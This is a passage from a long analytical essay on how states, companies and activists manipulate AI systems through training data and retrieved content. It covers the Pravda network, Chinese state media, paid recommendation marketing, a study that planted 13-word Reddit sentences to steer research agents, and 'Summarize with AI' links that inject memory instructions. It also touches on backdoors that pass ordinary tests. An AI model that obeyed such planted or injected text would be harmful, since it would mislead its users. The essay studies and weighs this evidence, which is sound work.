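| Robustness is good in itself, whatever the system does | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The second row is weaker evidence than the first because almost half of all the statements took no position on attackers. Of the 46 that did, 83% treated attackers as bad. Authors called users of attacks "malicious" or "malevolent".

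One of the 91 papers, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), illustrates the reasoning. Its authors broke 13 published defences and told their designers before making the results public. They argued that the paper would help defence designers much more than it would help "an actual malicious actor". This is careful and responsible by the standards of computer security, but their argument leaves out the possibility that some people who use such attacks might have a good reason.

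The study also counted who funded the 91 papers. The US or other armed forces helped fund 32, civilian government bodies 60 and companies 28, and many papers had more than one source. The researchers suggest that funders can influence a field's priorities. Their figures cannot show that this happened, because they did not report whether military-funded papers were more likely to treat attackers as bad, and they did not compare the 91 papers with other machine-learning papers. Someone could now make part of that comparison using the dataset from *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which contains the impact statements from every paper at the same conference and the type of institution each author worked for.

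The study has other limits. It covers one conference in one year, and 58 of the 88 statements mostly repeated their papers' conclusions or plans for future work. Authors had to write the statements, and may have written whatever seemed least likely to annoy a reviewer. Searching for "robust" in titles also favoured people who value robustness. The coders had a view of their own, and two of them, Kendra Albert and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, had also written *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The study gives no figure for how often the coders disagreed.

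The evidence on poisoning in particular is even weaker, because only about four of the 91 titles mention poisoning or backdoors. The study gives good reason to think that researchers in this field seldom questioned, at least in print, whether a system deserved protection, but it reveals little about how they regarded poisoners.

### In defence of the word "attacker"

The security framing has a good deal in its favour, because poisoning can hurt people who are not involved in any dispute. In the attacks on SpamBayes that Nelson and colleagues described, the victim was an ordinary user who lost legitimate email. In the experiments with poisoned agents, the victim would be someone whose computer ran a stranger's program. It seems fair to call the person responsible an attacker in both cases.

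Security researchers can also defend the adversary as a worst-case assumption, much as Kearns and Li used it. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in a theoretical paper on corrupted inputs, point out that a learner that succeeds against an adversary also succeeds in every less hostile setting. A developer with such a learner does not need to know whether bad data came from a criminal, a protester or a broken sensor, which is useful because developers usually cannot find out. If a method depended on motive, developers would have to guess the motive from the data, and a dishonest poisoner could pretend to be an honest one.

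Users benefit from robustness too. When authors in the 2021 study gave examples of how people might use their work, they mostly mentioned self-driving cars and health care. A passenger wants the car to recognise a stop sign whatever somebody has stuck on it, and a patient wants a correct diagnosis whether or not the hospital's software comes from an admirable company. Even a poisoner with a just cause cannot easily protect these people, because a backdoor planted in protest will work for anyone who discovers the trigger.

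However, a worst-case method is less neutral than it looks, because it needs a measure of damage even though it does not need a theory of the attacker's motive. Researchers usually measure damage by the learner's errors. But if police use a face recogniser to track down peaceful protesters, the damage comes from its correct answers. A proof that the system resists attack would still be valid, but it would not show that this resistance is desirable.

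The word "attacker" works well as a technical term for whoever controls the bad data. Problems arise when researchers go on to judge that person, or assume that a better defence is the only remedy. In the 2021 study, 11 statements did not treat robustness as good in itself, which shows that researchers can avoid this. The researchers who wrote them often noted that the value of robustness depended on what the system was for, and some were still trying to improve robustness.

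### The adversary as ally

Other researchers tried to replace this framing. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) surveyed work that uses attacks for beneficial ends in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good: Reframing the Adversary as an Ally*. They call attacks neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent. They count an attack as beneficial if it has a legitimate human rights or humanitarian motive, whereas worst-case analysis leaves motive out.

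Some of the survey's examples would have fit the work of Albert and colleagues. Several tools make small changes to photographs of faces so that recognition software cannot identify the people in them. Two of these tools, Fawkes and LowKey, are a form of poisoning because they depend on the altered photographs getting into the software's training data. But most of the survey covers uses unrelated to protest, such as explaining a model's decisions, making a model fairer to minorities, or adapting it to a new task with little data.

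The survey also includes companies that put backdoors in their own models. The owner trains the model to respond in a particular way to a secret trigger, then uses the trigger to prove ownership if somebody copies the model. Attackers use the same technique, but here it protects the company's property. An "ally" in this survey can therefore be a citizen hiding from a company or a company guarding its assets, so calling someone an ally does not establish whose interests should prevail.

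Researchers had partly professional motives for the reframing. Al-Maliki and colleagues present beneficial uses as a way to sustain the field's growth. They cite an estimate that only about 60 of 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning used realistic settings, and say that leading researchers had begun to question the point of publishing more attacks and defences.

The survey's threat model also has a gap, because it does not assume that anyone will defend against the attack outside safety and security applications. But a company that wants to recognise faces has good reason to resist cloaking, and the survey's table of applications lists both Fawkes and LowKey as less effective against a determined opponent. Someone who helps the people in the photographs is still the company's adversary, and the company will respond like any other defender.

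Related work on using data to bargain with developers, or to steer their systems collectively, developed largely outside the core of adversarial machine learning. In 2021, Albert, Delano and colleagues complained that research on resisting machine-learning systems came almost entirely from outsiders.

### Papers since 2025

The 2021 study asked whether authors treated robustness as good in itself and attackers as bad. Asking the same questions about how six papers from 2025 and 2026 describe poisoning gives a mixed picture of how far the reframing has spread. The six papers were chosen by hand, so they can only illustrate the range of views. Most of the answers also come from definitions and threat models, where authors say less about their values than they do in impact statements.

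Two general guides still treat the poisoner as the enemy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) defines poisoning as inserting "malicious data" into a training set, and recommends checking the data and training more resilient models. That definition makes malice part of the technique, whoever uses it. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes an adversary who wants to make a model produce false results.

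*Phantom Transfer* (2026) sets an attacker against an AI lab. The attacker poisons a dataset so that a model will speak well of a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and the lab tries to catch the poison. The paper's concern is "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves somebody's interests. The secrecy is enough to make the attacker look bad. Unlike the older framing, this one counts harm to everybody the model might influence, as well as the lab's loss.

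The same shift appears in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), where the poisoner is a scientific fraudster who wants AI research agents to use false data. The attack succeeded at least partly in 59% of runs. The paper calls this "poisoning", but it is retrieval manipulation, because the agents find the data after training. The paper treats the attacker as bad because of the fraud, not because of any harm to the AI company.

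The clearest dissent comes from *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising writing by swapping letters for others that look alike. The paper describes data poisoning as a response to unequal data ownership, data exploitation and privacy violations. "If everyone wants your data, oblige them," it says, but adds that it is arguing for a state of mind, not vigilantism.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They study the tools that opponents of AI use and group them with artists' concerns about consent and lost work under the heading "creator resistance". They treat people who poison data as creators with reasons for doing so, but offer their findings to platform moderators and to developers who want to clean their data.

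Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 count. The closest study is *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which coded 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. It found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. Misuse by bad actors came up in 37%, most often in work on backdoors, and none of the papers reported warning the maker of a vulnerable system before publication. Some researchers working on defences claimed that their work carried no risks, or even that it was morally noble.

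Lent and colleagues want researchers to behave like "white hat" hackers, who find flaws to get them fixed. They are asking for better conduct within the security framing, and their coding did not cover whether an attack might help people harmed by a system. They also did not count funding, although they noticed military and defence institutions among the authors' affiliations.

### What practitioners worry about

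People who build AI systems have worried about poisoning for some time. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites interviews with 28 organisations, whose largest concern was poisoning. Its own survey of 139 practitioners found that poisoning and evasion had occurred in practice.

But the attacks in research papers often did not resemble those practitioners could expect. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. Almost 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and about 30% used no data from public sources. Yet in 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. The researchers concluded that the field had assumed too powerful an attacker. Later evidence that 250 documents can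 be enough weakens this objection for models trained on the open web, but the objection still applies to a company that trains only on its own records.

A small recent survey hints that fear of attackers may depend on training. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. They found no such link for a background in machine learning, though the result for an education in machine learning only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056, against 0.035 for an education in security). With only 12 people, this is barely evidence. These surveys measured worry, experience and access, which leaves open whether practitioners think some poisoners have a fair complaint.

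## Do states manipulate AI systems through their data?

The best-known suspected case of poisoning by a state is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The network's enormous output is well documented, and chatbots sometimes cite its sites when they search the web. Accounts of the network tend to merge these facts with the claim that it has changed trained models, which nobody has yet shown. The best evidence that state media can change trained models comes from China, where the government most likely intended the material for human readers.

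### Millions of articles

VIGINUM, the French government agency that counters foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites at 182 web addresses, up from the five sites VIGINUM first found. The sites publish only material that software has copied from Telegram channels and Russian outlets such as RT and TASS, then translated for audiences that include Cameroon, NATO and speakers of Basque.

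The report estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, found an average of 213.4 per site, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. With such a small sample, the estimate depends heavily on which sites were chosen. The Serbian-language site alone published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles counted, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. The researchers therefore thought their estimate was too low, and they were probably right.

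Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then gave the figure a different meaning. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* said that 3.6 million articles from 2024 were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The American Sunlight Project had measured a rate of publication in early 2025 and had not counted the articles from 2024. A count of articles also doesn't measure how many of them reached a chatbot's answers.

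It is harder to establish whether the network's operators are targeting AI at all. The American Sunlight Project thought the network might have been built for what it called LLM grooming, the mass publication of propaganda meant for language models to absorb or cite. Its main evidence was that the sites are hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. But a cheap automated site intended for people might be just as hard to use. The project also considered that the operators might simply want to saturate the web, or might hope people will believe a claim they keep meeting in different places.

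Some pro-Russian propagandists want to manipulate AI systems through their data. Sadeghi and Blachez report that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows what he hoped to do, but not who runs the Pravda network or whether the method works.

European governments have treated the network as hostile propaganda, and EU sanctions cover its domains. Israel is also suspected of trying to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website, supposedly run by an American think tank, that published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had built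 the site and had received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. *The Guardian* described the project as an attempt to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments, but no one has measured whether it did.

### What chatbots repeat

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network about a third of the time. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated them in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and gave no clear answer in the rest.

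NewsGuard normally asks about each claim in three voices: a neutral user, a user who assumes the claim is true, and a propagandist who wants help writing false material. That would make 45 prompts per chatbot and 450 answers in this audit. A chatbot that helps the propagandist is being misused, but it does not necessarily treat the claim as true. If chatbots comply with the propagandist more often than they mislead the other two, a single percentage for all three voices overstates how often an ordinary user would be misled.

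A sceptical audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 its researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 English prompts. They adapted five from NewsGuard's report, wrote three about broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and wrote five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

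The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own 416 answers contain little more than 52 separate cases (13 prompts for each of four chatbots), because three of the four chatbots gave consistent answers to the same prompt about 96% of the time. The two audits also tested different chatbots with different questions. Neither percentage measures how often people encounter Russian propaganda through a chatbot, because nobody sampled the questions that people ask.

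Audits in 2026 tested newer claims. For *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) asked the free version of Anthropic's Claude about ten false claims from Russian sources and ten from Iranian or pro-Iranian ones. In the two prompt styles that imitate typical users, Claude repeated the Russian claims in 3 of 20 answers and the Iranian claims in 4 of 20. In one answer, it cited a Pravda page and wrongly confirmed that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. The story came from a fake video with the magazine's logo.

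NewsGuard called the result on Russian claims a sharp increase because in seven earlier audits Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of answers to such users. If the true rate were still 4%, three or more cases in 20 would occur by chance about one time in 23. A real increase is therefore plausible, but the sample is only 20 answers about ten claims, and the plausible range for the new rate is about 3% to 38%.

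For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July they asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading question about each one. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

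NPR then looked at ordinary search results for the same questions, and counted a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search engines failed to challenge the narratives more often than the chatbots did, and both cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and those in Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the narratives more than half the time. Google objected that such questions are rare, and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

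| Audit | Chatbots | Answers | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | About 450 | 15 stories from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 13 prompts, both broad and obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude only | 60 | 10 Russian and 10 Iranian claims | 15% (Russian) and 20% (Iranian) repeated the claim, typical users only |
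| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 180 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives | About 25% did not fully debunk the claim |

Chatbots may be no more likely to repeat state propaganda than other false claims. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of false claims on controversial news topics, not only Russian ones. This is close to the rate in the 2025 audit of Pravda stories.

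### Gaps in the news

A chatbot may repeat a Pravda story because nobody else has written about the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* offers suggestive evidence for this. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from prompts about obscure details, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained such a link. The paper concludes that the chatbots' mistakes reflected missing information, with little sign of successful grooming.

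The pattern is real, but it distinguishes between the two explanations less clearly than the researchers suggest. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of prompts. But a propagandist who understands search would choose obscure subjects, or invent them, because no reliable page exists to compete. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes Russian stories falsely claiming that Ukraine's president used stolen aid money to buy a hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. Multiple chatbots repeated these stories and cited propaganda sites. Reliable outlets have no reason to write about a purchase that never happened until the rumour has spread. The researchers acknowledge that somebody can create such a void artificially.

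The audits mostly concern retrieval manipulation. The chatbots had access to the web and often linked to the misleading page. Fact-checkers can reduce this harm by publishing. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

Blocking the offending sites has limited effect. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported recurring Russian narratives. A blocklist missed most of the supporting results, because much of this material appeared on mainstream sites.

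Ordinary state media can have a similar effect even without false stories. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave language models articles from different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the system had retrieved. The shift was largest with English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

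### Has state media changed trained models?

The Pravda network's articles have reached at least one source of AI training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Wikipedia is another possible route into training data. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in several language editions of Wikipedia, most of them to a single site about Crimea.

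But developers filter Common Crawl before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, which describes a model designed to serve languages more equally, reports removing Russian-language propaganda and any domain under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites. The model's developers knew of no earlier model whose training data had been filtered this way.

DFRLab tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had absorbed by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could continue the text. The test used the base version, which has had no post-training. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times that year. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 Doppelgänger pages.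 DFRLab could not run the test on the Pravda network because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

The test is good evidence that the RT article was in the training data, but weaker evidence of influence, since a model can memorise a text and, after post-training, still label its claims false. DFRLab nevertheless wrote that the Pravda pages in Common Crawl would "almost certainly skew" future answers, citing the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model. But that finding was about making a model produce gibberish after a rare trigger, whereas training data already contains a great deal of ordinary reporting on the war in Ukraine, so 40,000 pages may have little effect on what a model learns about it. Far less is written about an obscure villa, so the network could plausibly change what a model learns by publishing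 an invented story about one.

Chinese state media provides much better evidence of an effect on trained models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 730,000 articles, some from newspapers following government scripts and the rest from an app that teaches users approved political doctrine. It found 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, that shared long passages with these articles. That is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering by domain would miss most of them.

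To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of copies of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on little Chinese text. Each copy received one of three sets of documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. The researchers then gave each model standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and the model trained on scripted news answered no.

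This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it separates state-written news from Chinese text in general. It probably exaggerates the effect in an ordinary model, because the researchers added the articles in a concentrated dose after the main pretraining, with little other Chinese text to balance them. They call the design an imperfect approximation, which they chose because training many large models from scratch would cost too much.

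Waight and colleagues could not control what went into commercial models, so they compared answers across languages. Nine people rated pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries that each contain most speakers of their main language, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Chinese text that the state did not influence might also be more patriotic than English text, and the researchers grant that no single result is decisive. State influence still seems the most likely explanation for the results together.

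This influence is probably not data poisoning, since Waight and colleagues believe it has so far been indirect and unintentional. A government that scripts the news for its citizens also shapes the AI systems later trained on that news. But the finding gives other governments a reason to try to influence AI systems on purpose.

Independent publishers may be making such manipulation easier. Li and colleagues traced state-funded media, including both editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets such as RT, through FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages for training language models. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English pages from state-funded media in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest increase came mainly because independent outlets stopped letting crawlers copy their pages, while most controlled outlets still allowed it.

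The 93% figure relies on the 2025 classifications, which the researchers applied to every year. The 2025 list had moved US government broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%, which is still a large increase. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Smaller languages are much more exposed. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and more than half of the state media pages in each language came from controlled outlets.

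### Models from rival countries

Governments and users also worry that a model made in a rival country may carry behaviour that that country's government wanted. The developer controls all of the training, so nobody has to slip anything past a filter. The worry covers both backdoors and the quite different problem of political bias or censorship, which any user can find by asking the right question.

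There is plenty of evidence for the first. China openly requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. In *DeepSeek for healthcare*, researchers asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about public health crises, including the SARS outbreak of 2002, the early handling of Covid-19 and the spread of HIV in Henan province. They found its accounts highly biased. Their warning that a state-aligned model might also distort medical statistics or diagnoses to suit official policy was speculative.

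Finding this kind of bias in a model does not show who put it there. Waight and colleagues found that American models, which no Chinese regulator controls, leaned towards Beijing when people used them in Chinese. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the rules on what it may say, and that outsiders can rarely separate these causes. Intervention after training also happens outside China. Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

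Some tests could help narrow down the cause of a bias. If it comes from the pretraining text, it should already be present in the base model and should often vary with the language of the question. If it comes from censorship rules, it is more likely to appear during post-training, as refusals or stock phrases. A backdoor might change how the model does an unrelated task, such as writing a program, whenever a request contains a particular word. Such a change would not prove intent, because training a model to avoid a political subject could accidentally disrupt other work that mentions it.

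A clean test result would not be very reassuring, because the poisoned agents in *Agentic Backdoors* also passed ordinary tests. Someone who planted a backdoor for a government could choose a trigger that occurs only on one ministry's computers, and an evaluator who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by asking the model questions. A model's opinion of the Chinese Communist Party is of little help in deciding whether to look for a backdoor.

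## Do companies manipulate AI systems through their data?

Companies manipulate what AI systems recommend, and some hire specialists to do it. Almost all the documented cases are retrieval manipulation by sellers who want chatbots to recommend their products. Evidence that any company has poisoned the training data of a rival or a public chatbot is much harder to find, although the experiments with Citroën and Renault suggest such poisoning could work on small models.

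### Paying to be recommended

Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting web pages to rank well in search results. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing. For example, a manufacturer might publish clear specifications for its blood pressure monitors so that chatbots describe them accurately.

In the Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Wang Dingtao of a digital-culture industry association describes a typical job. The GEO firm and its customer choose which chatbots and questions to target, such as which fitness band to buy. The firm writes articles about the product, places them on websites, and asks the chatbots the questions again. The job is successful if the brand was missing from the answers before and now appears. Customers are often small or new brands that cannot afford large advertising campaigns.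 Makers of health products and cosmetics are also keen, because their profit margins are high and industry standards are loose.

This before-and-after test is weak evidence that GEO works. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question on the same day, and other websites change in the meantime. To show that its articles caused the change, a firm would have to ask each question many times and compare the results with those for brands it had not promoted.

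The same method works for products that don't exist. In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed GEO firms on its annual consumer rights programme. *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, by Lv, describes the firms as mass-producing false information. In one case, an imaginary smart bracelet got onto chatbots' lists of recommended products. Three months later, the Beijing Youth Daily found that the business had continued and that the programme had brought it to more people's attention. Some firms had only changed their sales pitch, and now offered to improve the "accuracy" of AI models' information about a brand.

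*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators and experts used the term "AI data poisoning" for what the programme had shown. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was more careful, telling the Beijing Youth Daily that people should first separate training problems from retrieval problems. He compared planted search material to a doctored reference room. If a chatbot recommends a product days after the first articles about it appear, it has almost certainly found them through search, since developers don't retrain their models that quickly.

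Chinese lawyers have tried to define when marketing becomes manipulation. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, treat publishing true, checkable information as normal competition, even if a company repeats it often, but consider invented rankings and fake expert reviews deceptive. They find it harder to classify a campaign in which no single statement is clearly false, but the selection and repetition lead a chatbot to a one-sided conclusion. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes testing whether a practice is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. A forum post by a company employee posing as a satisfied customer would fail the transparency test even if all its claims about the product were accurate. Transparency is especially hard to maintain in chatbot answers, because a chatbot that summarises an advertisement may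 leave out the advertising label.

### Thirteen words on Reddit

In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported that as few as 13 words could often manipulate the agents behind "tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search". A Russian report, Antipov (2026), named ChatGPT in its headline, *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit*. The research, from Cornell Tech, did not include an attack on OpenAI's or Google's system.

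In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) attacked three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A research agent turns a user's question into several web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Pages written by users, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. An attacker cannot predict the exact searches but may not need to, because the same user-written pages kept coming up for different questions on a topic. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

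The researchers asked each agent 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and Mexican restaurants near Austin. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added a sentence of about 13 words to the short extract the agent received, leaving the real web unchanged. The sentence recommended a product or business that the researchers had made up.

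The attack succeeds if the search returns the altered page and the agent then names the product in its report:

P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, if page returned)

Across all the questions, the agents named the product in 22% to 37% of reports. For Co-STORM, the figure was about 31% (0.606 × 0.506). The paper's abstract highlights the second factor, which ranged from 38% to 51%.

| Agent | Altered page returned | Product named, if page returned | Product named, all questions | Product named, all questions, with full threads |
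|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

The last column comes from a more demanding version of the experiment, in which the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of extracts of about 25 words. The main experiment assumed that the planted sentence would appear in the extract, which a real commenter cannot count on. For the whole-thread version, the researchers targeted three pages per topic and added about 130 words at the end of each thread.

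The researchers also chose their targets after watching the agents' own searches, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary search results. But they put the text at the end of the page, where it was least likely to be read, and a determined seller could use fake votes to move a comment up. The researchers did not test how long such a comment would survive moderation.

Agents named some invented products more often than others. When the altered page appeared, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%.

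The evidence on commercial systems is indirect. Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to Google's and OpenAI's research agents and counted the sources each agent cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, so the attack might well work there. OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages among 748 sources, though it may have read others without citing them. ChatGPT was therefore a poor example to use in the headline.

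Filtering out text with high perplexity would remove real Reddit comments before the planted sentences, because the planted sentences were more fluent. Blocking all user-written sites stops the attack, and it lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still think blocking has a substantial downside, because they doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand advice.

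Sellers already seem to be trying this. After the first draft of the paper attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said they were dealing with similar posts, and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports. According to Antipov, Reddit said it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to show that they are human.

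### Instructions in an assistant's memory

A planted comment has to compete with other pages every time somebody asks a question. Some companies have tried to get a more lasting advantage by changing what a user's assistant remembers. Many assistants keep notes about their user between conversations, such as a preferred writing style. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

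The researchers looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one company sold security products. The most aggressive requests put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools for making the buttons are easy to find, and their makers advertise them as a way to be cited more often by AI.

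Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it is a form of prompt injection. The instruction affects one person's assistant until that person deletes it, and it leaves the model unchanged. Microsoft counted only attempts, and does not say how many people clicked or how often an assistant went on to recommend the company. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical.

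### Fines in China

Regulators in China have fined at least two GEO firms. In June 2026, the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined the first, Baifu, 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). According to the National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026), inspectors found that the firm had paid 2,400 yuan for six fake award plaques on its office wall. It had also published articles claiming a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had copied the idea from competitors' publicity and spread the articles across several sites to improve its own ranking in AI search.

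The investigation also found that Baifu used chatbots to write promotional articles from whatever material a customer supplied, then paid agents to place them. It did not check whether the articles were true. It promised customers that they would appear among the first three or five names in an AI answer.

In October the Shenzhen regulator fined a second firm the same amount. ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that the firm had tested chatbots to learn which content they tended to use, then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms.

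Both regulators relied on the law against false advertising, which made their cases much easier to prove. Chen and Zhu explain that an invented rating can be illegal even if no AI system repeats it and no customer believes it. A regulator must prove more to show that a firm disrupted an AI service, because a chatbot that quotes a false claim may still be working normally. Chen and Zhu suggest asking the same questions repeatedly over several weeks and comparing the answers with the firm's records of what it published. According to ITHome, the Beijing regulator did think that Baifu had interfered with AI search, but the published details mostly concern the firm's lies about itself.

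The fines may be too small to deter anyone. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes China's new voluntary standards for GEO, which cover contracts, pricing, measures of success and manipulation. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, expects binding rules to follow, as they did after the same television programme exposed abuses in online advertising a decade ago. Comparable penalties in other countries are hard to find, although laws against fake reviews should apply whether a person or a chatbot reads the review.

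### Doctored data for research agents

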